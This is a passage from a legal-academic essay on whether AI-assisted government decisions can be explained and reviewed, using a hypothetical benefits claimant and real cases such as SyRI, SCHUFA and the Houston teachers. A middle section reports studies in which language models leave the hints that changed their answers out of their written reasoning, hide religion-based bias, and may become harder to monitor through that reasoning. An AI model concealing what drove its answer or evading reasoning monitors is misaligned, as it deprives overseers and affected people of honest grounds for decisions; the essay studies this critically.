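The agency can produce a counterfactual explanation by changing entries in a claim and rerunning the model. Suppose Ms K.'s score falls by 0.05 for every extra €100 of declared monthly earnings. It would then reach the cut-off of 0.75 at €740 and fall below it at any higher amount, so the agency could truthfully write that the model would not have flagged her claim if she had declared more than €740.

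Anyone with access to the model can check that sentence by entering the new figure, which is an advantage over attribution. If Ms K.'s payslips show that she earned €760, she can prove that a wrong entry led to the flag. An auditor can look for discrimination in the same way, by changing only a claimant's sex and seeing whether the score changes.

But one score has many true counterfactuals. Ms K.'s claim might also have scored 0.70 with one late report instead of two, and 0.56 if she had not moved. The agency chooses which of these to send her, and it may prefer the one she is least able to dispute.

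Counterfactuals were also designed partly to show people how to get a better result next time. A loan applicant, for example, can save more money and reapply. But Ms K. is accused over a claim she has already made, and if she really earns €620, she could have avoided the flag only by overstating her earnings. From the sentence about €740, she can learn where the model's boundary lies, but not why earnings below it are suspicious or whether she broke a rule.

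### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models write a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks much more like a legal reason than a column of figures does. To test its faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

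Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length is not a sign of fuller disclosure.

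Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. He asked 498 questions with and without hints, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to the hinted answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Young attributes DeepSeek-R1's higher score this time, 74.8 per cent, to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Grading the same passages differently raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent. These studies show that omissions are common, but they don't establish a rate that a court could apply to another model.

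The type of hint also affected how often models acknowledged it. They did so in 79.4 per cent of cases when the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 53.9 per cent when it was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. An official who asks a language model to assess a claim and adds that she thinks it is fraudulent gives the model a similar hint. The advice may then repeat her suspicion with no sign that it came from her. The judge in the humanities grants case had a similar concern, suspecting that ChatGPT had given the answer its user wanted.

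Models' final answers also reveal less than the reasoning before them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. An agency would probably paste only the answer into its letter, because it is shorter and tidier, and so leave out the more informative reasoning.

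Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to benefit decisions than multiple-choice questions are. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, they gave seven language models files on loans, jobs and university places, changing one detail at a time. When two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one.

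Across 2,500 applications, that model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses in which the decision changed. Most effects in the study were small, and the models often cited the detail that had influenced them. But this example is troubling for a reviewing court because either letter would look reasonable by itself, and the bias appeared only when researchers compared the two files.

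### Omissions, and how much they matter

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that researchers have drawn too strong a conclusion from hint tests. Any short text leaves out most of a model's calculation, so one that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. They replaced each passage that had failed the hint test with three dots. For up to 60 per cent of the passages, depending on the model and the type of hint, the answer then changed, so the passage must have contributed to it.

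They also asked models to answer the same question repeatedly. In nearly 90 per cent of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts. Repeating the question made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or data tags.

This correction is fair, and it suggests that written reasoning is often connected to how the system reached its answer. It doesn't help Ms K. much, though, partly because she will receive one letter, not 16. EU judges accept that legal reasons may be incomplete, but a fact that changed the outcome is the one she most needs to know.

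Written reasoning is still valuable to investigators. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading it can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. If the reasoning behind a refusal mentions the applicant's religion, a court has strong evidence that something went wrong, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that religion played no part.

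That value may decline. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what the reasoning contains. Improvements in basic training and some design changes increased the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

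A public body that relies on this kind of explanation should repeat its tests whenever it changes models, because a study of the old model may provide little evidence about whether the new one's reasoning is faithful.

### Explanations tested against the purposes of reasons

An explanation might be useful to engineers without serving the legal purposes of giving reasons. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four such purposes: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect the autonomy of the people involved and to strengthen the decision maker's authority. They ask whether explanations shown to the people affected by AI systems can serve each purpose.

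They find that explanations do little to improve the decision itself. A human official may think harder if she knows she will have to explain herself, but a prediction model calculates the same score whether or not software explains it afterwards. They also doubt that explanations help people challenge decisions. Engineers developed explanation methods to find faults in their systems. An attribution gives an expert a clue to investigate, but most claimants could not interpret it without help. The agency and the claimant are often opponents, so the agency has an incentive to choose an explanation that is hard to attack.

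As for autonomy, they question whether a machine can acknowledge a person's humanity at all, but leave the answer to philosophers.

Explanations do serve the fourth purpose, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this dangerous. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification. They also cite a review of several hundred papers, which found that researchers were increasingly studying how explanations persuade and satisfy users, while interest in explaining how systems work had levelled off or fallen. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

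Wasserman Rozen and colleagues have in mind a machine that decides alone, and their argument is strongest there. The official in Ms K.'s case could still reconsider after reading an explanation. If she saw that late reports had contributed most to the score, she might remember that the agency normally sends a warning for those, and start an investigation instead of suspending the payments. The explanation would then have improved the decision by giving her something to check. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also concede that they have no alternative to offer.

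### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand. In a passage that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote, she describes the usual explanation as a second model "supposed to replicate most of the behavior of a black box". A perfect copy could replace the original, but if the copy is imperfect, some explanations must be wrong. If an agency's copy disagreed with the real model on 5 per cent of 10,000 flagged claims, 500 people would receive an explanation from a model that would not have flagged them.

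Rudin's best-known example is a set of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, the secret tool that the Wisconsin court considered in *Loomis*. A defence lawyer can read the rules in a few seconds and object that they treat young men differently from young women.

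For ordinary records, readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones, though many people assume they are much less so. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets arranged in rows and columns. The readable models added up a separate contribution from each feature, so a person could see what each feature did. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Ms K.'s file also consists of data in rows and columns. The result doesn't extend to tasks such as reading hearing transcripts or medical scans, where complex models have a much clearer advantage.

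An agency can use its own cases to measure how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model. If a readable fraud model were right about 83 per cent of its flags instead of 85, then 1,700 of every 10,000 people flagged would be flagged wrongly, instead of 1,500. To offset this, better explanations would have to help at least 200 more people get their errors corrected. That seems achievable if those people can see exactly how the model treated them, but the agency could confirm it only from its own appeal records.

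Simple systems can also become complex over time. Beaudouin and colleagues recall that early expert systems, which followed rules written by people, became so complex that their users could not easily understand them. Even a model made of short rules may be too hard to follow in practice if it has 400 of them.

Even if the model were short and accurate, the agency would still need to show that it is allowed to stop someone's payments on the basis of a generalisation about claimants. If the model gave three points for each late report and flagged everyone with six, Ms K. would know precisely why it flagged her, and she could check the count and argue that the rule was unfair. But the rule would still be a generalisation about claimants who report late.

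### What the agency could put in its letter

A readable rule could serve as the stated reason if the law allows the agency to act on the facts in it. An explanation from an opaque model can also lead the official to a ground she can check. For example, she might check Ms K.'s earnings because the explanation cited them, and the employer might confirm that they were twice what Ms K. declared. It would then hardly matter whether the explanation accurately described how the model produced its advice.

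Attributions, counterfactuals and the model's written reasoning should serve mainly as evidence. The agency could disclose them to Ms K., naming the method used and explaining what it measures. It could also disclose them to an expert who can rerun the model and try other methods. They would help Ms K. find errors and help a court look for unlawful factors, but they should not replace the official's finding about what she did.

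The letter would mislead her if it said "we suspended your payments because you reported late twice" only because one explanation method ranked late reporting as the top feature. It would mislead her more if the agency had a separate language model explain the score. That model would have no access to the calculation, so its explanation would only be a guess about which facts in the file had mattered, though it would probably be written well enough to be convincing.

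## Do officials who receive AI advice still decide for themselves?

Even if an agency disclosed everything it knew about Ms K.'s score, nobody would have decided whether she broke a rule unless the official had made up her own mind. Under English law, someone who holds a statutory power may take advice on how to use it but must make the decision herself. Researchers have run experiments that bear on whether officials obey this rule when the advice comes from an AI system.

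### Delegation and fettering

The English rule against delegation forbids the holder of a power from letting someone else exercise it without legal authority. Civil servants may normally decide on behalf of their minister, but Sales warns against assuming that this extends to an automated system. A related rule, against fettering, forbids an official from following a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers the individual case.

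Taking advice breaks neither rule unless the adviser in effect dictates the result. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the policy had given the decision to a minister who had no power to make it. An agency that suspends payments whenever a model flags a claim has a similar policy.

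The agency could reply that its cut-off of 0.75 is an ordinary rule of thumb, which English law allows. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25, and a company that had spent millions on cheaper gas cylinders complained. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials may apply a general rule as long as they are willing to listen to someone with something new to say. Sales adds that judges increasingly value consistent policies. But the official has to be able to act on what she hears, and she can't weigh an excuse for late reporting against a score with unknown grounds, as she could against a rule about late reports.

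Sales suggests that a decision made with an automated system could be lawful if a human decision maker can show that her oversight was meaningful, that she had the authority and competence to change the result, and that she considered all the relevant data. Ms K.'s official can probably show that she had the authority, if her agency lets staff dismiss a flag. Competence is harder to show, because she would need some way to recognise a mistaken flag.

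It is also hard for the official to consider all the relevant data. Suppose she reads the file and notices the two late reports. She can't tell whether they were already factored into the model's output, so she doesn't know whether they are new information or whether she would be counting them against Ms K. twice.

Sales also proposes that judges ask whether the official considered how the system's inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how uncertain its predictions are, and how much weight to give facts outside the system. A caseworker with dozens of flags to clear could hardly do all this for each claimant. Her agency could do some of it in advance and give her written guidance, but she would still have to work out which outside facts matter in Ms K.'s case. Sales thinks the rule against fettering may mean that officials can use AI only as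 an aid where they have discretion, for example to raise "red flags" that a person examines more closely.

Few courts have applied these rules to software. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) say English judges could treat blind reliance on an automated prompt as fettering, as a failure to consider relevant matters, or as a breach of the duty to make adequate inquiries. They note that no court had yet done so. In Canada, the judge in *Mehrara* dismissed as "speculative" the argument that the Chinook tool had fettered a visa officer, according to Administrative Law Matters.

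### When a score counts as the decision

Under EU data protection law, the question is whether the automated output was already the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a specific basis for a solely automated decision with significant effects, such as a law that permits it and includes safeguards. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result.

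The Court of Justice of the EU limited that escape in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, how it had calculated their score. The company described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a poor score.

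The Court of Justice held that calculating SCHUFA's credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made a decision.

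The ruling concerned a private company's scores and contracts with its customers, so it doesn't directly settle how the GDPR applies to a benefits agency. But the reasoning fits Ms K.'s case well, particularly if an outside supplier runs the model. If her agency's officials suspend nearly everyone the model flags, the score could count as the decision even though a person signed the letter. The suspension would then be unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied.

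The court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score for the rule to apply. How often officials disagree with the system can be a misleading measure of their reliance on it. An official who dismissed 20 of every 100 flags at random would, on average, let 17 wrongful claims through and spare three of the 15 honest people, while the other 12 would still lose their payments. Her agency could report that staff rejected a fifth of the system's advice, although she had not considered any case properly. An official who investigated every claim might reject fewer flags and make far better decisions.

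### Experiments on following advice

Many laws assume that a human reviewer will catch an AI system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. The least demanding restrict only decisions made entirely by a system. Others, such as a Washington State law on facial recognition, require "meaningful human review" of important decisions. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

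He also argues that such policies can do harm, because a government may adopt a faulty tool believing that staff will correct its errors, and then blame the staff when they don't. Ms K.'s official would be in that position if the agency gave the official a score, no time to investigate, and formal responsibility for the outcome.

Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, which is undue deference to a machine's advice. Researchers first identified it in aircraft cockpits. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found the bias to be a "fairly robust and generic effect" across several fields.

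The first experiments in public administration had different results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021, with a total of 2,854 participants. Participants acted as school board members who had to decide about renewing teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they received a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a numerical prediction of future performance, and the two conflicted. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the number, and the rest that a human expert had.

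In each experiment, people were no more likely to follow the number when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. The participants in the third were civil servants, who followed the algorithm slightly less often than the expert. That experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that relied partly on nationality to select benefit applicants for checks. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials wary of algorithms. They also point out that pilots and doctors, unlike most of their participants, have long worked with reliable automation and learned to trust it.

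Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people don't defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert, but this doesn't show that officials decide for themselves. The rules on delegation and fettering forbid an official to defer blindly to either. A school board that accepted every expert's number without reading the evaluations would not be deciding for itself, even though it would show no automation bias in this experiment.

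The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest predicted performance had a traditionally Moroccan name, while for others all the teachers had Dutch names. Participants were more likely to act on the low prediction when the name was Moroccan, whether they thought the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, possibly because the scandal had also made them more alert to discrimination.

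Kazim and Tomlinson report a similar finding from a study of real bail decisions in the US state of Kentucky. Judges there were more likely to override an algorithm's recommendation in favour of harsher conditions when the defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white. The judges were exercising their own judgment, but their overrides made outcomes less equal.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating. About 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from a system that either discriminated or had been designed to be fair. They followed the two systems' advice equally often, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect.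 In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Officials can do better when they have information that the system lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could do this without understanding the model because they had heard the allegation from the caller and could read the family's records.

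This difference may explain much of the conflict between the studies. Participants in the hiring experiment saw one recommendation at a time, so they had little evidence of whether the system favoured men or women in general. The staff in Allegheny could compare each score with other information about the same family. Kazim and Tomlinson cite experiments consistent with this explanation, in which people relied too heavily on automation whose output was difficult to verify, even when they had only one task. A heavy workload could also make people over-rely on a system that they did not particularly trust.

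A score that nobody can explain is about as hard to check as advice can be. Ms K.'s official must either accept the score or carry out a full investigation, and accepting it is much easier if many claims are waiting.

### Advice from language models

Language models give reasons with their advice, which an official can check, but people can find those reasons persuasive even when the reasons are wrong. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors and scored about 85 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning. The other half, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases, scored about 73 per cent.

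All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient differs from deciding a benefit claim. Still, these doctors had more relevant expertise than most officials who will receive such advice, and they were free to ignore what the AI advised.

In the JudgeGPT experiment, however, training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves. The two results are compatible because training can change how people use a model without making them good at noticing its errors.

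Explaining a system's weaknesses to its users may not help either. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research in which people stopped trusting an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes, but relied on it more once they learned why it might err, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

Better models will make this problem harder to notice, because staff who rarely find a mistake have less reason to keep looking. Better models will also make the problem less harmful, since fewer mistakes will get through. If a model is right more often than its users, they may make decisions less accurate by overruling it, as the probation officers in Huq's examples did. The legal demand for independent judgment can therefore conflict with the aim of minimizing errors. This conflict largely disappears if the official's task is to find information the model could not have had, for instance by asking Ms K.

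### The health scientist and the control panels

In February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist who worked at McMaster University and had a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Powell (2026) reports in *When AI gets it wrong* that the refusal letter described her job duties as wiring control circuits, building control and robot panels, and programming. The department concluded that these duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. Adé had never done any of this work or mentioned it in her application.

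The department said in the letter's disclaimer that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and that an officer had verified all the generated content. Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not "comprehend how any human being could make this decision", according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), which retells a Toronto Star report. Vukelic believes the AI tool invented the duties. That seems the most likely explanation, but no court or public inquiry has established it, and an officer could conceivably have confused two files.

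The department answered that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no part in it. This matches its general position. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for its minister, states that the department's tools do not refuse applications and that trained officers make all refusals. The department also told a reporter that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*.

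If the AI tool did invent the duties, the department's answer depends on a very narrow idea of what deciding involves. Even if the tool recommended nothing, once it had described Adé as someone who wires control circuits, a refusal followed almost automatically from the rules on work experience. An official who accepts a false summary of the facts has given up much of the decision, even if she applies the law herself. Under Sales's conditions, she has not considered all the relevant data, because she has not compared the summary with the application.

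Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Neither Powell nor Peoples Gazette reports a new decision. Adé could object effectively because the letter contained a specific statement that anyone could compare with her application. If it had contained only a low suitability score, she might never have learned that the department had the wrong job in mind.

Time pressure may help explain how an officer could approve such a letter. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application. Adé had applied for permanent residence, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on her file. But an officer with two minutes would struggle to read a work history, let alone check a summary of it.

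The error in a second Canadian case probably did not come from AI, although it looks like another AI mistake. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, the Federal Court considered a 2024 decision to take away the refugee status of a Hungarian man convicted in his home country of harassing his former partner. To show that harassment is a serious crime, the adjudicator had quoted an earlier Federal Court ruling that did not exist. Justice Grant found it "completely unclear" where the quotation had come from, and sent the case back because the quotation appeared to settle the main question.

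Nobody raised the use of AI in the case, although language models are known to invent citations. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that even the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, does not believe AI was involved. He thinks the adjudicator was careless and had misunderstood the many rulings the government had submitted. The refugee board directs its members not to use AI when they write decisions. The ruling is therefore not evidence about AI advice, but it is a reminder that officials can make the same kind of error without AI.

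In both cases, an official could have found the mistake within minutes by opening the application or looking for the ruling. Likewise, the official's ability to check the undeclared bank account protects Ms K. only if the official contacts the bank before stopping the payments.

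## Can courts and affected people test advice that nobody can explain?

When an official accepts AI advice without checking it, the person affected has to find any mistake in it. Ms K. would have to learn that a model had flagged her claim, see the data it used and how it performed in tests, and take this evidence to a court or tribunal able to assess it. She could do all of this without an explanation of her score. But some people will not learn that a model was involved, because the public body will not say whether it uses AI.

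### Finding out that officials used AI

Thomas Elsbury's business handles claims for UK tax relief on research and development. He suspected that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was writing letters with a language model. According to Linklaters' *UK's HMRC ordered to provide details regarding use of AI*, he pointed to American spellings and long dashes in the letters. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request about the use of tools such as ChatGPT by the team that checks these claims.

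HMRC replied that it held relevant information but would not release it, because doing so could harm tax collection. Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information in the UK. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts that HMRC then said it should have refused even to confirm that it held any information, and that the Commissioner accepted this. Elsbury appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, argued his own case and won (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025).

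The tribunal found the Commissioner had given too much weight to "unsubstantiated and unevidenced" risks of fraud and too little to the benefits of transparency, according to Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation*. The tribunal called HMRC's change of position "untenable". Pinsent Masons' *AI freedom of information ruling sends warning to HMRC* reports that the tribunal ordered HMRC to confirm whether it held the information.

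This was a limited victory. The tribunal did not have to decide whether HMRC had used AI, and a taxpayer could not learn from an answer about the team's tools whether AI had contributed to the decision about her. Elsbury also needed nearly 20 months to get this far, whereas people normally have three months to begin a judicial review in England. He had letters he could search for signs of AI, such as long dashes, although people use those too. A short letter telling Ms K. that her payments had stopped might contain no such signs.

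### The Dutch nitrogen model

A person who knows that officials used a computer model next needs to see what went into it. Dutch judges dealt with this in a case about farms, whose nitrogen emissions damage sensitive habitats such as peat bogs. Under a national programme that began in 2015, ministers predicted a fall in nitrogen pollution and let new or growing businesses use up part of it. A farmer who wanted to expand ran a program called AERIUS and attached its calculation to the permit application. If the extra nitrogen fitted within the available room, the province could grant the permit without a separate study of the nitrogen's effects. An environmental group challenged several of these permits.

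The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands (the Council of State), accepted that such a system could be a "black box" to objectors. They could not check what a decision was based on, which put them at a disadvantage in court. The judges therefore required the ministers to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in good time and without being asked, so that people could assess them or have an expert do so, and the court could use them to review the permits.

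The ministers had published 190 factsheets about AERIUS, but the court still found gaps. One factsheet gave the percentage of farms in each province that would probably close, which affected how much room was left for others. The province cited a research report for these percentages, but the judges could not derive them from it. The ministers had also not published the calculations behind the threshold below which a business needed no permit. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten such defects, which the court thought the ministers could probably repair.

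AERIUS's calculations themselves may have been sound. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, evaluated the model after taking over its maintenance and concluded that it calculated nitrogen pollution correctly. Its results agreed with those of other models and fitted the measurements about as well. A public body can therefore have a model that performs well and still break the duty to disclose what went into it, which counts against the view that a good test record is enough.

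Benhadi traces the duty to two earlier cases about noise. In 2015 the court considered a plan to rebuild a ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the noise calculations from the published report, because it lacked the coordinates used in the model. She argued that the objectors could have made an appointment to see them. The court disagreed and held that she had to attach the data, publish them digitally, or at least say in the report where people could inspect them.

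An agency could meet this standard with an inscrutable model, because an expert can reproduce a result without understanding it. Ms K.'s agency could publish what its developers counted as a wrongful claim, which years of data they used and why they chose a cut-off of 0.75. It could also let her expert run the model. All the gaps in the AERIUS case concerned choices that people had made and could explain. If the agency explained every such choice, Ms K. could criticise the model much more effectively, but she still would not know why her claim scored 0.81.

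### A fraud system the court could not verify

The Dutch state disclosed far less about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. SyRI linked government files on residents, using up to 17 categories of data. It gave points for each sign of risk, and analysts reviewed the cases that scored above a cut-off. If they agreed that a case was worth investigating, the authorities received a risk report, which they could keep for two years without telling the person. The authorities could not penalise anyone based on the report alone.

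Several civil society groups sued the state over SyRI in The Hague District Court, which ruled in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020). The groups said SyRI used deep learning, while the state said it was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had refused to disclose the model or the signs of risk and had offered nothing else they could check. The state argued that disclosure would lead people to change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges assumed that the authorities were not yet using deep learning.

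The judges held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". They agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use technology against it. The state said that its inspectors had validated the model, but the judges could not confirm this. They also worried about discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in areas they regarded as problem districts. The analysts' review did not reassure the judges, because outsiders did not know how the analysts made the final selection.

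For people like Ms K., the most useful part of the ruling is that the state lost because it would not provide evidence of what its software had done. In the Canadian cases about Chinook, applicants who had no such evidence lost. The Hague court also treated a risk report as a significant intrusion even though it could only lead to an investigation. An agency that used scores only to choose whom to investigate would therefore still have to show that its system could be checked in some way.

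The claimants won, but they never learned how SyRI worked because the court refused to order the state to hand over the model. It is uncertain how the judges would have treated a system that was open to inspection but inscrutable. They quoted a warning from the Council of State's advisers that an authority relying even partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions, but they did not base the ruling on it. They also left open whether other legal safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model, and noted that no independent body reviewed each SyRI project in advance. A government could argue that such a review would make up for that lack of insight.

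The ruling affected more than SyRI. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began to review its own fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned whether theirs were legal.

### The Houston teachers

In the United States, Houston's school district used performance scores to evaluate and dismiss teachers. The scores came from a statistical method called EVAAS, which predicts pupils' progress from their earlier test results and rates teachers against that prediction. The company that supplied EVAAS kept the details secret. Ravitch (2017), a critic of such scores, says in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* that the district dismissed 221 teachers in one year because of them.

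Experts disagreed about whether the method was any good. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Jesse Rothstein testified for the teachers, and Tom Kane and John Friedman for the district. In the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith asked whether a teacher could check her own score before losing her job over it, which he could answer without deciding which experts were right. The district conceded that it did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to. If it found a mistake in one teacher's score, it would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

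Smith let the teachers take this complaint to a jury, but he rejected their separate argument that the scores were too irrational for the Constitution to allow. Other US courts have been similarly lenient about the quality of such scores. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) summarises a Tennessee ruling that upheld them as a blunt but permissible tool. An American claimant may therefore have a better chance if she argues that she cannot test a score than if she argues that the system behind it is bad.

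The district settled before a jury heard the case, paid $237,000 in legal fees and stopped using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*. AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the teachers' national union, says the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them. A New Mexico court had gone further by suspending all consequences of teachers' scores until the state could prove that its system was reliable and fair, the National Education Policy Center reports.

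EVAAS was secret, but a statistician with full access could presumably have explained it. The Houston settlement required only that teachers be able to test or challenge a score, and an expert could partly do that even with a model nobody can explain. The expert could rerun the model, confirm the score, and check whether the records credited the teacher with the wrong pupils. But if the records were correct and a good teacher still scored low, the expert could do little to help.

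### An intelligible account of a credit score

Access to the software is little use to someone without an expert. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU considered what such a person should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post on the case, her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires, and another Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do to comply.

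*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. An algorithm alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. A detailed description of every step would not be enough either. The judges suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

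Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret. The judges held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is involved. This procedure deals well with secrecy, because a judge can examine what the customer cannot, but it doesn't help with complexity, since the judge would receive the same unreadable model.

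The ruling concerns a private company, but the GDPR also binds most public authorities. If Ms K. lives in the EU, her agency could owe her the same kind of account. The right applies at least to automated decisions covered by Article 22, and after *SCHUFA* a score may itself count as such a decision if the official draws strongly on it. Ms K.'s official had nothing else to draw on. If an official investigates for herself, the right may not apply, but she will then have her own grounds to give, so the right is most likely to apply where a public body's own reasons are weakest.

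Public bodies have defences that a credit scorer lacks. The GDPR lets member states restrict this right by law to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security. Governments would probably argue that fraud detection depends on secrecy, but the judgment in The Hague suggests that courts will not always accept this. The ruling does not bind judges in the UK.

The ruling's implications for an inscrutable model are harder to predict. Dun & Bradstreet had a method that it did not want to reveal. Ms K.'s agency could list her data and tell her how changes to each item would have affected her score, which is roughly what the judges suggested, but this would not state any principle behind the score. If national courts accept such counterfactuals, the agency could probably comply. If the courts insist on the principles "actually applied", an agency could not comply for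 a model whose principles nobody knows, and would have to stop using it in this way.

### Why ordinary judicial review fits badly

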